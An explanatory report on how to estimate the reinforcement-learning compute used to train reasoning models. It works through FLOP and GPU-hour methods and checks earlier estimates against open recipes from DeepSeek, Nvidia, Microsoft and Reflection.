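# Estimating reinforcement-learning compute in closed reasoning models from open training recipes

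## What reinforcement learning adds to the cost of training a model

Training a large language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Developers train reasoning models, which write out pages of working before they give an answer, mainly in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems whose answers can be scored, and the training software adjusts the parameters according to the scores. People often compare models by the amount of computation used to train them, called "compute", and use it to decide which models regulators should examine.

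Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it trained on can estimate its pretraining compute with a simple calculation. Reinforcement-learning (RL) compute is harder to estimate, and OpenAI, xAI and most other developers of closed models (those whose weights and training details are not public) have not published it. Some developers of open models, such as DeepSeek, have published enough to calculate their RL compute, so their recipes are the natural starting point for estimating it in closed models.

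### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The size of its error at each position determines a small correction to its parameters. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Pretraining produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

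Post-training is everything developers do to the base model before release. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token prediction to a curated set of questions with good answers so that the model learns to answer questions. This takes little compute because the set is small. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, averaging some 5,400 tokens, for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3's base model. That is about 4.3 billion tokens, and even two or three passes over them add up to less than a thousandth of the pretraining text. Many developers then tune the model on human preferences between alternative answers, which mostly affects style.

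RL with verifiable rewards, a term coined in *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), is the newest addition. It trains a model on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics with a definite answer or code that has to pass tests.

DeepSeek printed one suitable competition problem in full, as a sample of its fine-tuning data. In the problem, n positive numbers a₁ to aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. The task is to find the only n for which Sₙ is a whole number. Sₙ simplifies to √(n⁴ + 289), and the answer is 12, where Sₙ is 145.

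In an RL step with DeepSeek's settings, the model generates 16 separate attempts at such a problem. Generation is partly random, so the attempts can use different methods and make different mistakes. Each complete attempt is called a rollout and can be tens of thousands of tokens long. A program then gives each rollout a 1 if its final answer matches the reference and a 0 otherwise, without checking the working.

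Suppose four of the 16 attempts reach the correct answer, 12. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then shifts the parameters to make the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the model. If all 16 attempts had been right, or all wrong, every score would equal the average and the model would have learned nothing from them, although generating them would have taken just as much compute.

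DeepSeek used 32 problems in each training step, with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 512 attempts. Its experimental model R1-Zero, which skipped supervised fine-tuning between pretraining and RL, trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

RL has a different cost structure from pretraining because its training text doesn't already exist. The model has to generate that text one token at a time before it can learn from it, and some of it turns out to be useless.

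### Measuring compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single multiplication or addition. People write totals as powers of ten because they are so large. For example, 1e24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

The standard rule for training comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

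The 6 in *CWM* (2025) is the number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, when the model processes the token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Learning also needs a backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on the parameters and on the values flowing through the network. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP.

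The rule leaves out part of the compute for attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. This part grows with the length of the text, and *CWM* puts it per token at 6 × text length × network width × number of layers. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because they worked with texts of 1,024 tokens, but ignoring it for rollouts thirty times as long risks a larger underestimate.

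A second refinement concerns which parameters to count. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which large parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and any given token passes through only a few of them (8 out of 256, plus one that all tokens share). The model has 671 billion parameters in total but only 37 billion active parameters, the ones that do any arithmetic for a given token. The rule needs the active count:

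6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, rounds this to 3e24. Using the total parameter count would give 6e25, which is eighteen times too much.

The other method starts from GPU-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour. DeepSeek used 2.664 million of them for pretraining, on Nvidia H800s. Converting them to FLOP requires multiplying by the chip's peak speed and by utilization, the share of that peak the job achieves. Outsiders usually have to assume the utilization, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek measured 385 trillion FLOP per second per chip for this model, or 38.9% of the peak for 16-bit arithmetic. Counting attention operations more generously gives 432 trillion and 43.7%.

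Multiplied by the published hours, these rates give 3.7e24 and 4.1e24 FLOP, both above the 3.3e24 from the rule. The gap comes from attention. The generous count includes every pair of tokens, while the stricter one includes only the half that the model needs, so each half accounts for the difference between the two rates, 47 trillion FLOP per second. Subtracting the other half as well leaves 338 trillion per second, which gives a total of 3.2e24 FLOP, within 2% of the rule. This agreement is partly expected, because engineers calculate the achieved rate from a similar count of operations, but it does show that the published hours, tokens and parameters are consistent with each other.

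Converting GPU-hours to FLOP is much less precise without a measured rate. Epoch AI had only Nvidia's figure of 140,000 GPU-hours for the RL stage of one Nvidia model, so it assumed 30% utilization and estimated 1.5e23 FLOP. Large training jobs tend to achieve 30 to 40% utilization, but RL may well differ, and a true figure of 10% would cut the estimate to a third. The chips' peak speed is also ambiguous, because they perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and RL jobs often mix the two.

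### Why the rule covered closed models, and what changed

An outsider looking at a closed model had to guess the parameters and tokens, or else the number of chips and the weeks they ran. Those guesses could be well off. But an estimate of pretraining was, to a good approximation, an estimate of the whole, because pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute at the time when EU officials drafted the AI Act, as Epoch AI wrote in a joint piece with policy writers from Google DeepMind. Leaving out the remainder understated the total by a tenth at worst, which is small beside the error in a guessed parameter count. DeepSeek-V3 sits beyond even the top of that range if one counts only what DeepSeek billed to post-training: 5,000 GPU-hours out of 2.788 million, or 0.2%. (Another 119,000 went into lengthening the texts the model can handle.)

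In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a chart OpenAI published, which shows o1's accuracy on AIME rising with both the compute used in training and the compute used to answer. OpenAI did not disclose how much RL compute o1 had used. Other closed developers followed with reasoning models and disclosed about as little. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training grew roughly tenfold every three to five months in this early period, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year.

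According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection pretrained its open model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens with 23.4 billion active parameters. The rule gives 3.3e24 FLOP, the same as for DeepSeek-V3, which is also open. DeepSeek turned V3's base model into R1 with 147,000 GPU-hours of further work. Reflection ran RL on Beam for four weeks on 10,500 chips of a newer and faster type, which is about 7 million GPU-hours if all of them ran throughout. An estimate based only on parameters and tokens would be the same for R1 and Beam. For closed models, outsiders often don't know even those two figures.

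### Three quantities that pass for one

A figure for a model's "RL compute" can refer to any of three quantities, which often differ by more than the uncertainty about chip speeds or utilization.

In the narrowest sense, RL compute is what the final RL run uses to generate, score and learn from the attempts that shaped the released model. For R1, the nearest published figure is about 41,000 GPU-hours, from 512 chips running for roughly 80 hours. It covers the training of R1 itself, which had two RL stages with some fine-tuning before each.

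DeepSeek's post-training total of 147,000 GPU-hours for R1 covers more than R1's own reinforcement learning. It also includes 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 101,000 for R1-Zero. Whether to count R1-Zero is a matter of judgment. R1 did not inherit its parameters, but DeepSeek used its solutions, after some rewriting, as R1's first fine-tuning examples. Counting it raises the total from 46,000 GPU-hours to 147,000, a little more than threefold.

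It is also unclear what to count as post-training. Epoch AI notes that compute totals often omit generating synthetic data, training the separate reward models that score answers no simple program can check, and running the larger "teacher" in distillation, where one model trains on the outputs of another. Its own totals leave out these uses, although it estimates that synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the model's pretraining. The 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training likewise exclude the hours that went into its teacher, a model of the R1 series from which DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3.

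Repeated runs also add to the total. Lambert recounts that the Allen Institute for AI tried four learning rates side by side during supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, running each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Together the four runs used about 37,000 GPU-hours, while a single run would have used about 9,000.

The broadest measure is all research compute, including every experiment that went into finding the recipe. Lambert writes that this can easily reach 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs; for Tülu 3, his team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on a small model before training the final one. This is a practitioner's judgment based on projects with modest final runs, which pushes the ratio up. A laboratory that uses millions of GPU-hours for one RL run probably doesn't have a hundred times as much compute for preliminary experiments. Better evidence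 is scarce. DeepSeek excludes earlier research and test runs from its V3 costs, and its table for R1 omits the trials it ran with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips. Epoch AI found no figures for research costs, even from the more open developers.

Company-wide compute shares can also be mistaken for the split within a single model. In a November 2026 talk, Lambert showed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. Post-training and RL rise from 5% at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The roughly eightfold gap at the end of 2026 doesn't mean that a current model gets eight times as much RL as pretraining, because the shares cover everything the companies run, including failed experiments. One pretrained base can also serve for several rounds of post-training, as DeepSeek's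 did for both V3 and R1.

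## How to count the compute in a reinforcement learning run

In pretraining, each token goes through the model once, forwards and backwards, so a single multiplication gives the total. RL puts the same token through the model several times. The model has to write it, other models may read and score it, and the training software then learns from it. The count is a sum over these operations:

RL compute ≈ active parameters × the sum, over all operations, of (tokens processed × FLOP per parameter)

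Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Training on it takes about 6 more, as in pretraining, for a total of about 8. Each extra forward pass over a finished answer adds about 2 per token. Many algorithms make one such pass through a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model used to limit how far training drifts, which brings the total to about 10.

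The number of tokens is itself a product:

tokens = steps × problems per step × attempts per problem × mean length of an attempt

Published estimates assume different amounts of compute per token. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, Epoch AI used 8 FLOP per active parameter per token. It counted 4 for generating the token, because attention takes an unusual amount of compute in that model, and 4 for the backward pass, with no separate forward pass for learning. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, it used the pretraining figure of 6, which leaves out generation. These choices matter less than the batch size, which developers often don't report. For R1-Zero, Epoch AI guessed 1,024 problems with 64 attempts each, or 65,536 attempts per step, but DeepSeek later reported 512.

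The word "step" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a whole batch of attempts or a single update. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a common setup in which the model generates one large batch of attempts and the trainer splits it into as many as eight parts, with one update for each. Multiplying the number of updates by the size of the large batch would then count every token up to eight times. Some trainers do train on the same attempts more than once, and each extra pass adds 6 FLOP per parameter per token but no generation compute.

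### A worked example

A hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters trains for 2,500 steps, with 250 problems per step and 16 attempts (rollouts) at each problem. Each rollout averages 10,000 tokens, so the run produces 10 million rollouts and 100 billion tokens.

| Operation | FLOP per parameter per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the attempts | 2 | 1e22 |
| Reference-model pass | 2 | 1e22 |
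| Learning | 6 | 3e22 |
| Sum | 10 | 5e22 |

Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5e24 FLOP, so this RL run adds about 1%.

Compute grows faster than answer length because attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. The attention formula in the previous section implies that attention takes (text length × network width × layers ÷ active parameters) times as much compute as the parameters do. If the invented model has a width of 8,192 and 60 layers, attention adds 10% to the parameter compute at 10,000 tokens, 98% at 100,000 and nearly ten times the parameter compute at a million. Lengthening attempts from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens therefore raises the run's total from 5.5e22 to about 1e24 FLOP, an eighteenfold increase for ten times the length.

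The compute for attention over a whole attempt grows with the square of the attempt's length, so using the mean length understates it. If half the attempts are 10,000 tokens long and half are 190,000, the mean is 100,000, but attention takes 81% more compute than if every attempt were 100,000 tokens long.

The compute that attention needs at a given length also depends on the model's design. Epoch AI estimates that attention compute matches parameter compute at around 5,000 tokens of preceding text in DeepSeek-V3 and around 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B. Other developers have deliberately reduced attention compute. In Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, only 10 of the 70 layers attend to the whole text, while the rest attend to the last 128 tokens. Based on the dimensions in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), attention uses about 0.5 times the parameter compute for a 100,000-token attempt, compared with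 3.4 times if every layer attended to the whole text. So for a closed model of unknown design, attention alone can make the total compute at this length uncertain by a factor of about three.

The active parameter count may depend on whether the model is reading or writing a token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 8 billion parameters per token read and 16 billion per token written.

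That distinction matters when the model works with tools, because it reads a lot of text that it didn't write, such as search results or error messages. The software that runs the model stores intermediate results for earlier text to avoid processing that text again, but these results go out of date when the parameters change. Reflection's system recomputes the whole conversation so far on the first turn after an update. The *Beam Model Technical Report* finds that newly processed input exceeded generated text through much of the run, even though the stored results covered more than 94% of the input. In the invented run, processing one new input token for every token written would add 1e22 FLOP, or 20%.

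Discarded rollouts can raise or lower the total, depending on whether the published token count includes them. Xiaomi, for example, discards groups of rollouts that all pass or all fail. Suppose half the invented run's rollouts are discarded before they reach the reference model or the learning step. If the 100 billion tokens are everything the model wrote, only 50 billion reach those steps and the total falls to 3e22. If they are only the tokens used in training, the model wrote 200 billion and the total rises to 6e22.

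A grader model can use as much compute as the rest of the run. Suppose a grader with 200 billion active parameters reads each 10,000-token attempt and writes 2,000 tokens of assessment. Over 10 million attempts, it would use 4.8e22 FLOP, nearly doubling the total. Reflection reduced its grading compute by sending its judge only the software and terminal solutions that had passed their automatic tests, and only the final code change from each. If a quarter of the attempts in our example passed and each change were 1,000 tokens long, the same grader would use 3e21 FLOP. In Xiaomi's larger model, grading took 12.7% of the RL compute.

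### Starting from GPU-hours

Many developers publish chip time instead of batch sizes and lengths. The conversion to FLOP is the same as for pretraining:

RL compute ≈ GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Utilization is the hard part to estimate. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues) recommends assuming 30% for large language models, but utilization in RL is probably well below that. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35% for pretraining. For RL, they assumed 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. 100,000 GPU-hours on chips with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second come to 1.1e23 FLOP at 30% utilization, 1.8e22 at 5% and 3.6e21 at 1%.

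The largest run by Khatri and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the GPU-hour and token methods. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200. These chips have a peak of about 2.5e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so assuming 30% utilization gives 2.7e23 FLOP. The paper's default settings are 768 attempts per step and at most 16,384 tokens for a problem and its answer. If every attempt had reached that limit, the token method would give 6e21 FLOP at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or somewhat under 8e21 with attention. That is about 35 times less than the GPU-hour estimate. The run may have used larger settings, but even with the largest batch and the longest answers the paper tried in any experiment, the token estimate is still about five times lower, so utilization can't have been much above 6%.

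This is a small model on very fast chips, which is an unfavourable combination. A frontier-sized model would probably do better.

### Why the chips do so little arithmetic

Generation speed is limited mainly by how fast a chip can load data from memory. To write a token, the chip has to load all the active parameters, which takes much longer than the one multiplication and one addition it then does with each. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang et al., 2026) explains that chips get around this by writing many rollouts in parallel, so that one load serves all of them. Learning doesn't have this problem because the whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once.

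The remedy stops working towards the end of a batch, when most rollouts have finished and a few long ones are still going. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, using eight Nvidia A40 chips, an 8-billion-parameter model and 128 rollouts per batch. While most rollouts were running, each chip performed 13.7 trillion FLOP per second, about 9% of its peak. Near the end, each performed 0.11 trillion, less than a thousandth of the peak. Generation took 64 to 82% of each step's time, and only one rollout was still running for about half to four-fifths of the generation time.

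Adding chips helps little, because every token depends on the one before it. When Zhao and colleagues split the model over eight chips instead of two, the time per token for a single remaining attempt fell by 37%. *DORA* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it claims that more compute can't flatten this tail.

Other measurements of the loss vary widely. With DeepSeek-R1 on 16 chips, *BatchGen* (2026) attributes 30 to 80% of generation time to the last eight or fewer of 256 attempts. Jacob and colleagues found smaller losses across four combinations of task and hardware. In their runs, 13 to 30% of GPU-hours went to idle chips and another 2.5 to 10% to half-empty batches. The runs achieved 57 to 83% of the best possible throughput, but this isn't utilization in the sense used here, because the best possible throughput is calculated within the memory limit. A run that scored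 100% could still be far below the chips' peak.

Tools and test environments add more waiting. Most environments run on separate servers without GPUs (Patel and AJ, 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*), and a slow response pauses generation in that rollout. Jacob and colleagues measured their largest idle losses on a database task with several rounds of tool use. In Beam's training, the median rollout took 12 minutes and about 2% took more than an hour. Roughly one training step in five included at least one rollout that had taken more than six hours.

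Together, these effects can produce a large error. Suppose the invented run achieves 30% utilization in learning and in the reference pass but 3% in writing, on chips with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second. The 4e22 FLOP of learning and reference passes take 37,000 GPU-hours, and the 1e22 FLOP of writing take 93,000. If the chips are also idle for 30% of the time, the run needs 185,000 GPU-hours and its overall utilization is 7.5%. An outsider who knew only the hours and assumed 30% utilization would estimate 2e23 FLOP, four times the true figure of 5e22.

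### Asynchronous training

In synchronous RL, the model writes a batch of responses, and the trainer updates the parameters before the model starts the next batch. In asynchronous RL, writing and training overlap. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a simple version that uses separate chips for each. The writing chips produce the first batch with the original parameters. While the trainer uses that batch to update the parameters, the writing chips produce a second batch with the original ones. If writing and training take equally long, neither set of chips has to wait for the other.

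The drawback is that the trainer learns from answers that an older version of the model wrote. PipelineRL reduces this lag by sending new parameters to the chips that generate answers as soon as the parameters are ready, even in the middle of an answer. Khatri and colleagues found that it reached similar final accuracy to the more usual method of generating whole batches and then training on them, but used less compute because it cut idle time. It worked best when they let the trainer get up to eight steps ahead. Reflection used the same approach for Beam, where the trainer was on average five versions ahead of the model that wrote the tokens it learned from.

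For the invented run, removing all the idle time would cut GPU-hours from 185,000 to 130,000 without changing the FLOP count. Real systems don't remove all of it. *ReFlow* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which a small lag between generation and training still leaves GPUs waiting for the longest rollouts, while a large lag makes training unstable. Asynchronous training can also add operations, because rollouts that miss a deadline are wasted and the model has to reprocess earlier text after its parameters are updated.

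Generation can still take most of the chip time when training is asynchronous. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 this way, and the trainer spent 75% of its time waiting for data, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). For the 7-billion-parameter model, seven machines generated attempts and two learned from them. Because those two were busy only about a quarter of the time, generation used about 14 times as much working chip time as learning. By the FLOP count, it should have used a third as much. An hour of generation therefore performed roughly a fortieth of the arithmetic of an hour of learning, or somewhat more if the run discarded many attempts.

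Xiaomi's much larger batches kept the chips busier. Generating responses and training on them each took about 44% of the RL cost for its larger model, so the gap in cost per FLOP between the two was closer to threefold. This range makes it hard to choose a utilization for a closed model, even when we know its developer trained asynchronously.

### What to include

Here, RL compute means the compute used to generate rollouts, score them and train on them in every RL run the developer made for the model. It includes discarded rollouts and running the graders, because the runs couldn't have gone ahead without them. Fine-tuning before RL, synthetic data, reward model training and abandoned runs belong in separate entries. The next table shows how much each would add to the invented run's 5e22 FLOP.

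| Item | Assumption | Added FLOP | Change | Part of RL compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 200 billion active parameters; reads every attempt and writes 2,000 tokens | 4.8e22 | +96% | Yes |
| Discarded rollouts | As many again as the trainer used | 1e22 | +20% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning before RL | 1 million examples of 8,000 tokens, two passes | 4.8e21 | +10% | No |
| Synthetic data | 200-billion-parameter teacher writes four drafts for each example kept | 1.3e22 | +26% | No |
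| Reward-model training | 50 billion active parameters; 1 million pairs of 2,000-token answers | 1.2e21 | +2% | No |
| Abandoned run | Developer restarts after 60% of the steps | 3e22 | +60% | No |

With everything included, the total is 1.6e23, three times the original figure. Reward-model training adds little to this total, but including an abandoned run raises it a lot, and outsiders rarely learn that there was one. Smaller restarts also make the two methods disagree. When Beam's trainer failed, the system went back to the last saved checkpoint and could lose the work done since. The GPU-hour total includes the time spent on that work, but a token count based on completed steps does not.

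The rule counts runs made for the model, whether or not the released model inherited their parameters, because of training schemes like Beam's. Reflection trained two specialist models with RL, one for agentic tasks and one for conversation and safety. It then released a third model, which started from an earlier checkpoint and was trained to match the specialists' predictions on its own attempts. A rule based on inheritance would therefore leave out nearly all of Beam's RL. The final merging stage used no rewards, but its compute can be counted like that of an RL step. The student generates text (2 FLOP per parameter per token), a teacher computes predictions for that text (2), and the student is updated (6). Beam's production runs used over 80 million rollouts, and the total passes 100 million with merging and preliminary tests.

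Experiments use much more compute still. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. These shares are company-wide, so they can't be applied to a single model's RL compute. They also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of FLOP is probably smaller than their share of spending.

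## What open recipes disclose about their budgets

DeepSeek-R1 is the best available test of these methods. Outsiders estimated its RL compute in early 2025, and later that year DeepSeek published the batch size and chip time needed to check the estimate. The estimate was about 50 times too high in FLOP but only about five times too high in chip time, because two large errors partly cancelled.

Other open developers have published less, and their RL budgets vary enormously relative to pretraining. Microsoft used roughly a ten-thousandth as much compute for Phi-4-reasoning-plus's RL as for its pretraining. Reflection probably used more chip time for Beam's RL than for its pretraining.

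### The early estimate for R1

Epoch AI published its estimate soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It concentrated on the experimental R1-Zero. DeepSeek's charts suggested about 8,000 training steps and an average answer of about 4,000 tokens. The batch size was missing, so Epoch AI took its guess of 65,536 attempts per step from an earlier DeepSeek project:

8,000 steps × 65,536 attempts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

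At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to about 6e23 FLOP, or 20% of the compute for pretraining DeepSeek-V3.

To convert 6e23 FLOP into dollars, Epoch AI assumed that the chips would run as efficiently in RL as in pretraining. It estimated that in pretraining they ran at 23% of their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, or about 345 trillion FLOP per second per chip. At that speed, the computation takes about 490,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which would cost about $1 million at $2 per chip-hour.

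Epoch AI then checked whether the result was plausible. A model has to write the tokens of each answer in sequence, so 8,000 steps of 4,000 tokens make a chain of 32 million tokens. At 50 tokens per second, the speed R1 achieved for customers, the chain would take seven to eight days, which is feasible. To check the cost, Epoch AI multiplied 2 trillion tokens by DeepSeek's price for V3 output. The $1 million estimate fell between the results of $600,000 at the discounted price and $2.2 million at the full price.

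Neither check could have detected a wrong batch size. The chain is the same length however many attempts run in parallel, and the price calculation assumes the figure of 2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI named the batch size as its largest source of uncertainty, but the alternative it mentioned, 512 problems instead of 1,024, would only have halved the total.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek first revealed R1's training cost in the supplementary material to the *Nature* version of its paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Training R1-Zero and R1 and creating the fine-tuning data took 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining V3 cost roughly another $6 million.

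Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1, including data creation, took 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of the 2.664 million that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Without data creation, the total is 142,000 GPU-hours, or 5.3%. Training R1-Zero alone took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining V3.

*DeepSeek-R1* also contains most of the information needed to reconstruct the token count. During R1-Zero's training, the software generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, with one update per batch. DeepSeek counts each update as a step, so the 10,400 steps used 5.3 million attempts (10,400 × 512). Multiplying 10,400 by 8,192 would give 16 times too many.

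DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and at 65,536 for the other 2,200. Even if every attempt had reached the cap, the model would have written only 211 billion tokens, about a tenth of the 2 trillion that Epoch AI estimated.

The actual number was much lower still, but DeepSeek shows the average answer length only in a chart. This estimate assumes an average of 4,000 tokens up to step 8,200, in line with Epoch AI's reading of the earlier chart. It assumes 12,000 tokens from then on, because DeepSeek reports that answers became much longer when it raised the cap at that step. On these assumptions, the first part of the run produced 17 billion tokens and the second 13 billion, for a total of about 30 billion.

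The compute per token also needs adjusting. Adding the forward pass for learning and the reference-model pass to Epoch AI's 8 FLOP per parameter brings the figure to 12:

30 billion tokens × 37 billion parameters × 12 ≈ 1.3e22 FLOP

This is 0.4% of V3's pretraining compute, compared with 3.8% of its chip time.

The GPU-hours lead to a similar conclusion. R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours would have produced 3.6e23 FLOP if every chip had run at its 16-bit peak throughout, so these chips could not have reached Epoch AI's 6e23 in 16-bit arithmetic. At the 5 to 20% utilization that Denain and Wu assumed for RL, they would have produced 1.8e22 to 7.2e22 FLOP, somewhat above the token estimate.

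The two methods agree exactly only if each chip averaged about 37 trillion FLOP per second, which is 3.7% of the 16-bit peak and about a tenth of the speed DeepSeek measured in pretraining. This rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two because it depends on a guess about answer lengths.

DeepSeek's fine-tuning data provides a rough check on the figure of 30 billion tokens for R1-Zero's run. The reasoning examples DeepSeek kept contain about 4.1 billion tokens, and it created the whole dataset in 5,000 GPU-hours. Each chip therefore generated at least 225 usable tokens per second, and more in total, because DeepSeek generated several answers to each problem and discarded the wrong ones. The R1-Zero figure works out to 83 tokens per second per chip. A lower rate makes sense for that run because the chips also had to train the model on the answers and wait for the longest ones to finish.

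### Why the estimate was wrong

Epoch AI assumed a batch 128 times too large. Its estimate of the token count was about 70 times too high, a smaller error because the real run had more steps and probably longer answers than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI also assumed too few FLOP per token, so its estimate of total compute was about 46 times too high.

Epoch AI's second large error partly offset its overestimate of the run's total arithmetic. It expected 345 trillion FLOP per second from each chip, about nine times what R1-Zero seems to have achieved, and so underestimated the chip time needed for a given amount of arithmetic. As a result, its estimate of 490,000 chip-hours was only about five times R1-Zero's actual 101,000.

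Knowing the batch size would have made the cost estimate less accurate. With 512 attempts per step and everything else unchanged, Epoch AI's method gives about 3,900 GPU-hours, or less than $8,000, which is 26 times too low.

Epoch AI calculated that RL would take as much chip time as pretraining only if utilization fell to around 5%, which it considered unrealistic. On the same 8-bit basis, R1-Zero's utilization was probably about half that. Epoch AI was still right that RL took much less chip time than pretraining, because the RL run was small.

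R1's training is harder to reconstruct than R1-Zero's because DeepSeek gives a step count for the second RL stage (1,700) but not for the first. At R1-Zero's rate of about 10 GPU-hours per step, R1's 41,000 GPU-hours would cover about 4,200 steps, or fewer if its answers were longer or fine-tuning took up much of the time. At R1-Zero's 37 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, R1 used about 5e21 FLOP, and the two runs together used about 1.9e22. This total is the one to use when estimating a closed model's compute from R1, rather than the 6e23 FLOP that Epoch AI used when it first compared R1 with OpenAI's models.

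### Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra

Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra by reducing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 253 billion parameters, fine-tuning it on reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, and then running RL on science problems. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that the RL run took about 140,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. That is about ten days on 576 GPUs.

Epoch AI's conversion to 1.5e23 FLOP assumes 30% utilization, which looks much too high in light of R1-Zero. Nvidia also reports a peak generation speed of 32 tokens per second "per GPU per prompt". It ran 72 copies of the model on 72 problems, with each copy working on one problem at a time, so the figure most likely means 32 tokens per second for each chip.

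If all the chips had generated text at this speed for the full 140,000 hours, they would have produced 16 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, generating those tokens and training on them would take 3.3e22 FLOP, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate. The true total must be lower, because the same chips had to stop generating during training. R1-Zero's rate would give 1.8e22 FLOP. If this reading of Nvidia's unit is correct, a range of 2e22 to 3e22 FLOP is more plausible than Epoch AI's 1.5e23.

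Nvidia mentions "> 90% utilization of the GPUs" in a discussion of how to fit the model into the chips' memory. This is not the share of peak arithmetic needed here, although an outsider could mistake it for that. A 90% share would be more than twice what DeepSeek achieved even in pretraining.

The 140,000 hours also leave out some later training. After the reasoning run, Nvidia did fewer than 120 steps of RL on following instructions and 30 steps on human preferences. Both were short compared with the reasoning run, which took ten days on 576 chips. During that run, a 70-billion-parameter model compared each answer with a reference answer. Even if it read every answer in full, that would add only about 7%.

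Nvidia's RL compute was a small share of pretraining compute, mostly because the base model was so large. Meta used about 4e25 FLOP to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, 12 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. Even Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's RL compute is only 0.4% of Llama's pretraining compute, and the lower range is less than 0.1%. Nvidia's run took almost exactly as much chip time as R1-Zero's and R1's combined.

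### Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus

Microsoft used a small budget to make two reasoning models from the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. The first, Phi-4-reasoning, had only fine-tuning. Microsoft then applied RL to it to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus, so the RL compute that Epoch AI lists under Phi-4-reasoning belongs to Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), each RL step used 64 mathematics problems with eight attempts each, and Microsoft released the model as it stood after 90 steps. Epoch AI estimated an average length of 10,000 tokens from the middle of a chart:

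90 steps × 512 attempts × 10,000 tokens ≈ 460 million tokens

At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that gave 4e19 FLOP, less than 0.01% of pretraining compute.

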